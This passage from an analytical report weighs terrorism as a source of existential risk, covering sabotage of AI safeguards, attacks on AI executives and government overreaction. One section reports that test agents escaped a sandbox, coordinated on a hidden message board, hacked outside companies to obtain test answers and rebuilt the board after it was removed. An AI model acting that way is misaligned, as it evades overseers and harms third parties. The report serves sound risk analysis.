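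These scores measure only whether a model supplied what the researchers asked for, so a bad answer would score the same as a useful one. Tech Against Terrorism found almost no sign that terrorists use the stripped models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This might not last, because a stripped open-weight model is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and so already meets most of the criteria in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. The usual reason to expect little from advanced AI, that terrorists prefer simple, dependable tools, may therefore not apply to these models.

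Closed models have weaknesses too. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that four leading chatbots would provide largely viable plans for terrorist attacks despite their safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Anthropic, which makes one of the four, objected that the investigators had no baseline without AI and so could not measure uplift, meaning how much the chatbots would have helped a terrorist. That objection is fair, but the safeguards still failed.

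In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on attempts to misuse its models, including several cases in biology, and said that it had disrupted the activity each time. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, took this as evidence that the risks "remain manageable". The report shows that monitoring can work, but it covers only the attempts Anthropic noticed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all attempts Anthropic catches.

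Almost all of this evidence concerns circumvention. The Boko Haram commanders who learned to get around chatbots' refusals did not disable them for other users. People who remove an open-weight model's safeguards and share the result come closer to disruption, since anyone can then download the modified version, but the original remains available with its safeguards intact. There is no sign that terrorists are doing this.

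### Insiders and stolen weights

Employees are best placed to disable a safeguard or copy a model's weights, because they already have the access an outsider would need to steal. A recent criminal case concerns this kind of access, although the alleged crime is bugging a room. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that he is accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed sensitive matters.

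Prosecutors say the former OpenAI engineer's phone contained photographs of another recorder and of television panels elsewhere in the company's offices. They also say he often exchanged messages with a representative of the Saudi royal family, who offered him a chance to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI reported no sign of improper access to its model weights or source code. *Ex-OpenAI Engineer To Be Released On Bond In Bugging Case* (Varona, 2026) reports that a judge on 24 November ordered his release on bond. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

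If the accusation is true, the engineer was spying on conversations, possibly for a state. That would be espionage, not terrorism, and nobody has suggested that the engineer tried to disable a safeguard. The case is relevant because an engineer is accused of bugging a room that was open only to executives and their assistants. A saboteur would have to get past much stronger barriers to reach the weights, but would start from the same position of trust.

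No terrorist group is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model. If open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, the main effect of stealing and publishing a closed model would be to give the public its abilities about six months early, unless open-weight developers decided not to publish an equivalent. If the model could help to bring down civilisation, the theft could still be disastrous, because governments might have used those six months to prepare their defences.

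### Two attacks in April 2026

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired at least 15 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. The shots shattered the front door but hit neither Gibson nor his young son, and a note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers", according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. The week before, Gibson had backed a $500 million data centre in his district that residents had protested against for months. Police believed the shooting was targeted but gave no details of a suspect or motive, Wu reported at the time in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. No arrest appears to have followed.

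Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. According to the criminal complaint, he had struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" through AI. Neither incident injured anyone.

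Moreno-Gama faces federal charges and eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into one that could carry a life sentence. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout for him. On 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

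The federal prosecutor in San Francisco said the authorities would treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. The document, if genuine, supports that description. Its author wrote that anyone who urged others to kill had to lead by example, so he had an audience in mind, as the gunman at the CDC did.

### Anti-technology violence

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, argues in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that these attacks were less of a break with the past than they seemed. He describes this extremism as a flexible set of beliefs whose ultimate goal is to eradicate technology. Believers regard technology as one self-sustaining "mega-machine" that threatens people's livelihoods, identity and survival. AI has become a favourite target partly because it raises all three fears.

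Lubrano divides the violence into two tracks. The first is attacks on infrastructure and technology companies. The attackers' strategy is that if every part of the technological system depends on every other, destroying the right part might bring down the rest. The second is attacks on people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers, which attract more attention and imitators. After the attack on Altman's home, some people online wrote that it should happen every night.

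Most of Lubrano's recent examples belong to the infrastructure track. An anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, on the night of the Indianapolis shooting, cutting power to arms factories. Earlier in 2026, the group Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands without electricity. Neither attack targeted an AI company, but both fit Lubrano's category because the attackers opposed technology in general.

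Lubrano concludes that such violence has been rising quietly for years and will probably continue on both tracks. The evidence that it is rising is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has built a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and that researchers have often misclassified them. Many, for example, have listed Kaczynski as an environmentalist. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres. That is a small number for a country with thousands of local governments.

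Lubrano recommends collecting better data, making infrastructure able to withstand and recover from attacks, and protecting the people most likely to be targets. Lubrano also recommends distinguishing violent extremists from the much larger number of people with lawful objections to AI, and warns that treating lawful objectors as a security threat would confirm what the extremists say about the system and might push some objectors towards violence.

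The days after the attack on Altman's home gave some support to this warning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers", people who warn that AI may cause extinction, to look at what they had helped incite. Others replied that AI executives had given similar warnings. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence. A forum moderator, or police monitoring everyone on the forum, could hardly have predicted the attack from that record.

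### Whether anyone aimed at a safeguard

Both attacks in April were aimed at what the attackers saw as the danger, not at a safeguard against it. According to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama attacked OpenAI because he thought AI would kill everyone. Whoever shot at Gibson's home apparently wanted to stop a building project. The man who broke into the Oklahoma radar site differs from them if he shared the militia's beliefs, because he would have mistaken a safeguard for a weapon.

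Physical violence is also a poor way to remove an AI safeguard. Burning down a data centre stops the model running there along with its filters, whereas an asteroid keeps coming if someone destroys the rocket meant to stop it. Copies of the model in other data centres would keep running, but they would have their own filters.

People are the exception to this, because the staff who monitor models and investigate suspicious accounts mostly work outside the data centres. If somebody had succeeded in burning down OpenAI's headquarters, its models would have stayed available to customers while many of the employees responsible for their safety were dead, injured or working from home. Independent testers are even more exposed, since a small firm or government institute may have only a few dozen specialists and little security. An attacker who wanted to stop AI could therefore weaken human oversight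 of it by accident, which would be systemic harm rather than a spoiler.

People who would like AI to replace humanity have the strongest motive to disable an AI system's safeguards while keeping the system running. Critch and Tsimerman discussed this motive hypothetically, but no one who holds it is known to have attacked an AI company or tried to steal its model weights.

### A window that stays open

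The product D × U × A × S, which multiplies the chances of the danger, an unrepeatable safeguard, an attempt and its success, gives a rough idea of what continuous operation does to the risk. Suppose that in any year when sabotage could be fatal, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will attempt it. For an asteroid mission that is vulnerable for a single year, A is 0.01. If the safeguards on a dangerous AI system had to hold for thirty years, the chance of at least one attempt would be

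1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.26.

The other terms are again guesses, with D at 1 in 100, U at 0.1 and S at 0.5. The risk is then about 1 in 7,700, compared with 1 in 200,000 if the window lasts one year.

U could vary greatly between safeguards. A developer that can take a faulty model offline within hours has a good chance of restoring the protection in time. If thieves have published the weights, no one can restore it, and U is close to 1. D, which again matters most, is the chance that a system exists that would cause existential harm if the safeguard failed. If no such system exists, the product is zero, however long the safeguard is down.

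*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, is among the works that expect this condition to be met before long. It accepts that current systems have not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities, but finds that the gap is narrowing rapidly and that an AI agent could acquire resources in hours where human attackers would take weeks or months. Part of its evidence is a project in which researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. That is a useful test of whether an agent can carry out a long task in the real world, but an agent that can do it may still be very far from being able to threaten civilisation.

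Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its public share offering that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to the Harvard Gazette. This is weak evidence about what Anthropic expects, because companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, a company would be unlikely to invent a risk like this about its main product.

On the other side, Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero because nobody had built one. A dangerous system may also not be enough to cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines which combinations of technical ability, human use, dependence on AI and inadequate safeguards could let a harmful process spread beyond society's ability to stop it. If a catastrophe needs several of these conditions at once, removing one safeguard will usually leave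 other chances to prevent it.

The failures so far suggest that D is very low for the systems now in use. Users have got past refusals many times, and in 2026 AI agents broke out of several test environments. The known damage from those breakouts was stolen credentials, intrusions into companies' systems and altered websites. Civilisation would already be in serious trouble if it had depended on any of those safeguards. But developers release more capable models every few months, so this evidence goes out of date quickly.

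### The agents that broke out

Those incidents support the strongest objection to treating AI safeguards as a terrorist target, which is that developers' choices and AI systems themselves defeat the safeguards far more often than terrorists do.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, which draws on OpenAI's report and an investigation by METR. The agents turned an internal software registry into a message board, coordinated with one another and looked for ways out. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. There they ran code on 41 production machines.

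Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI did not detect it until after it had been contained and the FBI informed. OpenAI later admitted there had been warning signs in the preceding weeks. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations whose websites or systems its models might have affected.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations and found a handful in which an error had given its Claude models internet access, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. The models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target and stole credentials and data. Another stopped when it recognised that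 its target was real. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

Meta and Google also traced incidents to misconfigured test environments. In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, made the mistake. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved the same outside firm. Outside testing is itself a safeguard, so one firm's mistake can weaken a protection that several developers rely on.

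The responsibility is mixed. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* notes that researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their normal safeguards for the tests. One of its experts concluded, "This is not evil AI." That reasonably describes the Anthropic and Meta incidents, in which the models did what the researchers had asked but on the wrong network. It is less convincing for OpenAI's agents, which got around the barriers. OpenAI itself attributed their behaviour to misalignment, meaning they pursued a goal in ways their makers had not intended.

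In the table's terms, the agents circumvented safeguards to finish their tasks, the developers had already disabled some of the safeguards themselves, and no terrorist was involved at any stage. The Belfer pre-mortem also supports the objection. Although its subject is terrorism, nearly everything it proposes to explain is a mistake by a developer, a distributor or a government, and its terrorists appear late and use what others have left unprotected.

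Supporters of the spoiler argument can reply that counting incidents leaves out what happens after each one. Developers generally want their safeguards to work, and when OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the breaches, they investigated, told the victims and tried to prevent a repeat. A saboteur would choose the moment when losing the safeguard would do the most harm, and would try to stop anyone from restoring it. Each attack would therefore have a higher U in the product, and a single one could be worse than a hundred accidents.

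The breaches also show how a saboteur might avoid notice. Anthropic's models had improper access to the internet in April, and the company found out in July. A hostile employee could have deliberately misconfigured the system in the same way, and colleagues would probably have assumed it was a careless mistake. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the hacks only because it looked for them, and that nobody knows how common autonomous hacking is.

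The reply is right that intention matters, but an AI system, like a terrorist, might resist a repair. According to a speaker on a podcast reported by IBM, OpenAI's researchers removed the agents' message board and later discovered that the agents had built another. Those agents were trying to get answers to a test and had no plan to harm anyone. A more capable system with worse goals would already have inside access, and it might be at least as persistent as a human saboteur.

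For now the objection is stronger than the reply. Developers have to contain their agents, check their test environments and limit who can change the settings whether or not terrorists are interested, and doing this well would also make sabotage harder. The possibility of terrorism mainly adds a reason to check for deliberate tampering when a safeguard fails, and to protect the relatively few people who know how to repair it.

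## When the reaction to an attack raises other risks

Ordinary terrorist attacks can also raise existential risk without the attackers intending it. Most of this added risk would come from how governments react, so estimating it means guessing what they will do after an attack.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways the reaction to an attack could raise other risks. First, it may block protective research. If terrorists killed many people with an engineered pathogen, for example, governments might halt work in synthetic biology, and scientists would then lack the tools to fight a much worse natural pandemic. Second, it may draw money and attention away from other dangers, such as asteroids. Third, a government may overreact and create a new danger itself, and a badly frightened one might do all three.

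Terrorism would then be what the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe this as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. To measure a risk factor, Ord imagines removing it and asks how far the total existential risk would fall. He puts the total for this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing great-power war might cut it by as much as a tenth of that, or 1 in 60.

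If terrorist attacks were responsible for a hundredth of the danger from great-power war, their contribution would be

1/60 × 1/100 = 1/6,000.

This is more than 150 times the illustrative figure of one in a million for an attack on an asteroid mission. But Ord's figures are personal judgements, the hundredth is a guess, and the calculation counts only wars that would not have happened without the attack. The assassination in Sarajevo in June 1914 set off the First World War, but historians still disagree about whether the great powers would soon have fought without it.

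### Money and attention after 9/11

*Counterterrorism Spending*, a Stimson Center report by a study group that included former budget officials, estimates that the United States spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism in fiscal years 2002 to 2017. That was nearly 15 per cent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget Congress sets each year. Annual spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008, 16 times the 2001 level. Jihadist attacks after 9/11 killed about six people a year in the United States, whereas the opioid fentanyl killed more than 20,000 in 2016. The report takes no position on whether the money was wasted, since a low death toll could also mean that the spending worked.

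The Stimson Center group's total includes spending on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. It also includes billions of dollars of unrelated spending that officials had labelled as war costs to get around budget limits, but it leaves out classified programmes. The group acknowledged that its estimate could be too high or too low.

Even an exact total would not show that counterterrorism took needed money from defences against existential risks, because some of those defences are very cheap. NASA's DART mission cost about $325 million, less than one part in 8,000 of the $2.8 trillion. Work on asteroids, Kallenborn and Ackerman's own example, also continued. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, a goal set before 9/11. If counterterrorism did crowd out this kind of work, it probably did so by taking up officials'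 attention.

Hurricane Katrina is a better test because investigators looked for this effect. The storm hit Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005, killed more than 1,300 people and overwhelmed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had joined the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) two years earlier. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) concluded that preparation for terrorism after 9/11 had "overshadowed" preparation for natural hazards. The Gulf Coast had received 91 federal disaster and emergency declarations in the previous ten years, all for natural hazards.

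The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had examined the department's priorities just before the storm. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) found that 12 of the 15 emergencies around which DHS built its national planning were terrorist attacks, and that almost three in four dollars of its grants to police, fire and other emergency services came from programmes focused on terrorism. The Inspector General's figures, in millions of dollars, show how quickly this happened:

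| Fiscal year | Grants focused on terrorism | Grants for all hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 |
| 2002 | 403 | 538 |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 |

Terrorism grants grew about 18-fold in four years, but grants for all hazards also grew about ninefold, so the increase for terrorism did not take money away from them. Some of the terrorism money was also useful in a hurricane. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 abilities DHS wanted emergency services to have, such as search and rescue, were common to terrorist attacks and other disasters. However, of the 39 emergency service departments that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards.

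The case that counterterrorism diverted money from disaster planning is stronger in some of the smaller decisions. In 2001 FEMA listed a major hurricane striking New Orleans among the three most likely catastrophes in the country. It later asked for an extra $4.5 million to plan for disasters in five high-risk communities, but did not get it. In July 2004 it cut other programmes to pay for a planning exercise in which a fictional hurricane, Pam, flooded New Orleans. A second series of exercises, due in April 2005, would have covered transport and communications, among other things, but FEMA's leaders never approved the funding. The whole Pam project cost $1.5 million, slightly less than the security overtime that DHS helped to fund at the 2005 Super Bowl.

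But FEMA had neglected preparing for catastrophes well before 9/11. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that the agency had stopped holding large exercises in 1998 and, apart from hurricane evacuation plans, had done no planning for catastrophic natural disasters before 2001. Engineers also traced the worst flooding in New Orleans to floodwalls designed long before the attacks. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said he had repeatedly warned the White House that the agency lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe, according to the Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*. Brown said this after resigning in disgrace and had a strong motive to blame others, but the unfunded plans support his account.

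After Hurricane Katrina, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found the country still unprepared for catastrophe. It asked how much worse the outcome would have been if the disaster had come without warning, as a biological attack on Boston might. If the committee was right, four years of concentrating on terrorism after September 11 had not prepared the country even for a terrorist attack. The focus on counterterrorism probably slowed improvement at FEMA, a weak agency, but nobody has shown how many of Katrina's victims would have lived without that focus.

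### More laboratories after the anthrax letters

Kallenborn and Ackerman predict, as their first form of systemic harm, that a biological attack will lead governments to restrict research. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on who could handle dangerous agents, but research expanded greatly. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) attributes the increased attention to biodefence, and the funding for it, to 9/11 and the letters.

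Laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents operate at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4). GAO counted five in the United States before the attacks and 15 by 2007, including at least one still only planned. At the next level down, BSL-3, 1,362 laboratories were registered with the CDC in 2008, according to The Scientist. The number of people with access to dangerous agents very likely grew too, though these figures count only laboratories. No federal agency was responsible for biosafety in all of these laboratories, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national strategy to oversee them.

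The causal claim is stronger here than for Katrina, because the money was explicitly a response to the attacks. But 9/11 and the anthrax letters came within weeks of each other, so we cannot separate their effects. Natural outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 also gave governments another reason to build.

It is much less clear whether the expansion made the world safer. More laboratories should produce more vaccines and treatments, which would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks, but they also mean more accidents and more insiders who could carry out an attack. If the FBI was right that an army scientist sent the letters, the government responded to an insider attack by giving many more people access, although it did not know the attacker was an insider when the expansion began. Tripling the number of people with access could roughly triple the risk. The added risk of extinction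 is smaller than this suggests, because anthrax and many of the other agents in these laboratories do not spread easily between people.

In the one major case so far, the danger came from too much enthusiasm for research, but Kallenborn and Ackerman's scenario could still come true after a different attack. The anthrax letters contained a naturally occurring bacterium, and an attack with an engineered virus might turn governments against synthetic biology as a whole. The Congressional Research Service warned that strict licensing, training requirements and limits on new laboratories could slow work on countermeasures.

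### Stripping the safeguards

In Kallenborn and Ackerman's main example of overreaction, a state hastily removes the limits on an artificial superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group, then loses control of the system. The terrorists only have to make a government angry or frightened enough to take a risk it would normally refuse, which requires no technical skill.

No state has a superintelligence, so the scenario is impossible for now, but governments have dropped other safeguards in a hurry. Within seven weeks of 9/11, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's powers of surveillance. The United States later tortured prisoners and invaded Iraq, partly because its leaders no longer felt able to tolerate risks they had lived with before. The restraints dropped after 9/11 were legal and political, so Congress or the courts could restore them. In 2015, for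 example, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, whereas a government that lost control of a superintelligence might be unable to regain it.

It is harder to see why hunting terrorists would require removing the safeguards. A system that could outthink every human could presumably find a few fugitives with its limits in place. Officials who fear another attack within days are more likely to be tempted to let the system act without human approval or read everyone's messages. Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe a slower form of overreaction, in which terrorism and repression reinforce each other in many countries for years, until societies are too unstable to deal with other dangers.

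### Lasting totalitarian rule

An attack might also lead to a totalitarian government that rules the whole world and never falls. Kallenborn and Ackerman think this could happen in two ways. Governments might introduce mass surveillance because they sincerely want to prevent attacks, and authoritarians might later take it over. Or would-be dictators might use an attack as an excuse to abolish civil liberties at once. The standard example is the Reichstag fire of February 1933, which destroyed much of Germany's parliament building. The government suspended basic rights the next day, and within a month parliament had given Hitler the power to make laws without it.

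Hitler was already chancellor when the Reichstag burned, and would probably have found another excuse. His regime also lasted only twelve years, because foreign armies destroyed it. To last, a totalitarian regime would have to survive everything that has brought down dictatorships before. A world government with only a 1 per cent chance of falling in any year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Totalitarianism would therefore be permanent only if its yearly chance of collapse fell almost to zero and stayed there.

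People who take the scenario seriously argue that a repressive world government could become permanent because it would have no foreign enemies and could use AI to find opponents before they organised. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen list facial recognition, predictive policing and software meant to read emotions among the tools that increase states' power over their citizens, and note that many countries have adopted AI surveillance quickly. But making repression easier falls far short of making it permanent, since rulers also fall to rivals in their own circle.

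Scholars disagree about whether such a regime would be an existential catastrophe even if it did last. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out the usual argument for counting it as one, which is that most future people would lead very poor lives, so the loss could be about as great as if humanity had died out early. Some people who doubt that extinction would be so bad would probably still count it, because the victims would be alive to suffer. One objection is that "existential" suggests that something stops existing, while humanity would go on under a dictatorship. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection but keeps the term because other writers already use it, and suggests that humanity's flourishing future could be the thing that stops existing.

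The other difficulty is that if only a lasting loss counts, people living under the new regime could never be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because they couldn't know whether the regime was permanent. Greaves prefers to judge an event by how much expected value it destroys. On that view, a takeover with an even chance of lasting for ever would destroy roughly half the expected value of humanity's future, and would count as a catastrophe on the day it happened, even if the regime later collapsed.

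The choice of definition greatly affects how dangerous terrorism looks. Counting totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe adds many possible perpetrators, because far more people have wanted to rule everyone than to kill everyone. It also makes overreaction one of the more plausible routes from a small attack to an existential catastrophe. Anyone who rejects the broader definition can still regard a totalitarian regime as a terrible outcome and worry about mass surveillance for that reason.

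### After a major AI-enabled attack

These forms of systemic harm could occur together after the first major terrorist attack in which AI played an important part. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that such an attack would most likely involve ordinary guns or explosives, with AI helping the attackers plan better or build a more powerful bomb. He expects it would add to the American public's dislike of AI and could lead to heavy-handed regulation, such as direct rules for safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls, and restrictions on distributing models.

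Brobst regards these mainly as harms, because they would slow American developers and help China. He wrote his article to warn AI companies to take conventional attacks more seriously, so he has a reason to stress the backlash. He also proposes that the companies help intelligence agencies identify suspicious accounts, even when the users have not clearly broken the rules. Surveillance might therefore increase before an attack as well as after one.

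Some of the measures could reduce existential risk. Restrictions on distributing models would limit the spread of open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release, but would also make it harder for independent researchers to find the models' faults. Rules for safety filters could force careless developers to match the careful ones. But legislators responding to a bombing would probably write rules about bombs, which would do little about engineered diseases or AI systems that escape control, and they might then consider the problem solved.

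Export controls could slow a reckless foreign developer or intensify the competition between states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that an AI arms race would discourage safety precautions and make international cooperation harder. Surveillance might catch the next attacker, but it would also create some of the tools a future dictator would need.

The size of the reaction would depend more on politics than on the death toll. An attack that barely met the Belfer pre-mortem's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries could change AI policy in every major country. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten, which many people consider far too high. If he is right, a reaction that raised or lowered this risk by 5 per cent of its value would change the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200. If the reaction had a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by that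 much and a 40 per cent chance of raising it, the expected effect would be a reduction of 1 in 1,000. If the chances were reversed, the expected effect would be an equal increase. Nobody has the evidence to say which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

### Good reactions and other shocks

Kallenborn and Ackerman's category includes only reactions that make things worse, so it exaggerates the danger unless the benefits of helpful reactions are subtracted. Ord calls the opposite of a risk factor a security factor, which the EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines as anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Some attacks might have been security factors overall. In 2004, after 9/11 and the recent exposure of a Pakistani nuclear smuggling network, the United Nations Security Council required every state to outlaw efforts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical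 or biological weapons. The growth of biodefence after the anthrax letters may also have saved more lives than it endangered.

Systemic harm also probably has little to do with terrorism in particular. In October 2014 the United States began a three-year pause in funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. The pause was close to the research moratorium that Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine, but it followed a series of accidents in government laboratories. Pandemics have also led governments to take emergency powers, and financial crises have drained budgets. A serious accident with an AI system could lead to most of the policies that Brobst expects from a terrorist attack.

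Terrorism can provoke more reaction per death than other shocks, as the spending after 9/11 suggests. It also gives a government a human enemy, and so a reason to watch and detain people, which an earthquake does not. Terrorists often want an overreaction, and they can choose targets to provoke a government and try again if it stays calm. In 2004 Osama bin Laden boasted of a policy of bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy, and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had already complained that the United States was spending billions against the terrorists' millions. The attackers in such cases intend the reaction, but not its effect on existential risk.

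## Whether terrorism should be a separate category

Governments sort large risks in several ways, and terrorism has a different place in each. Hazard-based sorting groups risks by what does the harm, such as a pathogen or an AI system, while actor-based sorting groups them by who causes it, such as a state or a terrorist. The choice affects which officials think about a danger and what they consider doing about it.

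### How governments sort risks now

The United States sorts global catastrophes by hazard. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires DHS and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of such risks, with a report to Congress every ten years. The law, codified in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, gives six examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Terrorism is not an example, though an "intentional" threat could come from terrorists. DHS must consult a long list of officials, including those of the FBI and NASA. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center, although DHS may add others.

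In RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the first assessment under the Act, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept the same list but narrowed emerging technologies to AI and synthetic biology. They covered synthetic biology under pandemics, so deliberate pandemics share a chapter with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for assessing the risk of deliberate or accidental ones.

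Britain mixes the two methods. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. The register covers 95 risks, and the most significant include terrorist attacks in public places, CBRN attacks, pandemics, floods and power cuts, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register lists terrorism separately but does not include existential terrorism, because officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

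The scoring in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) would also hide an existential risk. The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000, so an attack that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone in Britain. The lowest band for likelihood covers everything below 0.2 per cent, so a chance of one in a thousand would get the same score as one in a billion. That is reasonable for a document meant to help hospitals and local councils prepare, but nobody could use it to compare existential risks.

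The register's terrorism heading also covers more than terrorists. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an older online entry under that heading, concerns "terrorists, hostile states or criminals".

The clearest actor-based regime is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires states to outlaw efforts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also forbids states to help them and requires controls on the relevant materials. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority, which is much the same criterion Kallenborn and Ackerman use, so the Security Council did not have to define terrorism. But the resolution covers only those three kinds of weapon, so it would not apply to sabotaging an asteroid mission or stealing an AI model's weights.

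Laws on advanced AI use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies it to a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100 or more. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators have since lowered it to more than 50, as in California. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

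Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, which is 24 million times the laws' threshold of 50 deaths. A low threshold makes sense in a law meant to catch problems early, and it also covers anything worse. But these laws give developers no particular reason to treat a danger to everyone differently from one that could kill 50 people.

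If somebody deliberately released an engineered virus, RAND would class it as a pandemic, and Britain would probably class it as terrorism, at least until it spread. Resolution 1540 would apply if the person had no state backing, and the Californian law would apply if an AI model had given expert help. Existing categories therefore cover the release, but an attack on the people trying to stop the virus is much harder to classify.

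### Four questions for a category

A risk category is useful if it leads people to act differently. That depends on whether the danger has a distinct cause and calls for distinct remedies, whether some organisation is responsible for addressing it, and whether there is evidence about it that doesn't just repeat the evidence for another category.

Asteroids meet every criterion for a separate category. They have their own physics, their own remedy in deflection, an agency that looks for them, and a geological record of past impacts. AI meets the criteria less well, since Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe. They still include AI on their list, so a shortage of evidence alone isn't enough to exclude terrorism.

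Each of Kallenborn and Ackerman's pathways gets a different result:

| | Existential attack | Existential spoiler | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
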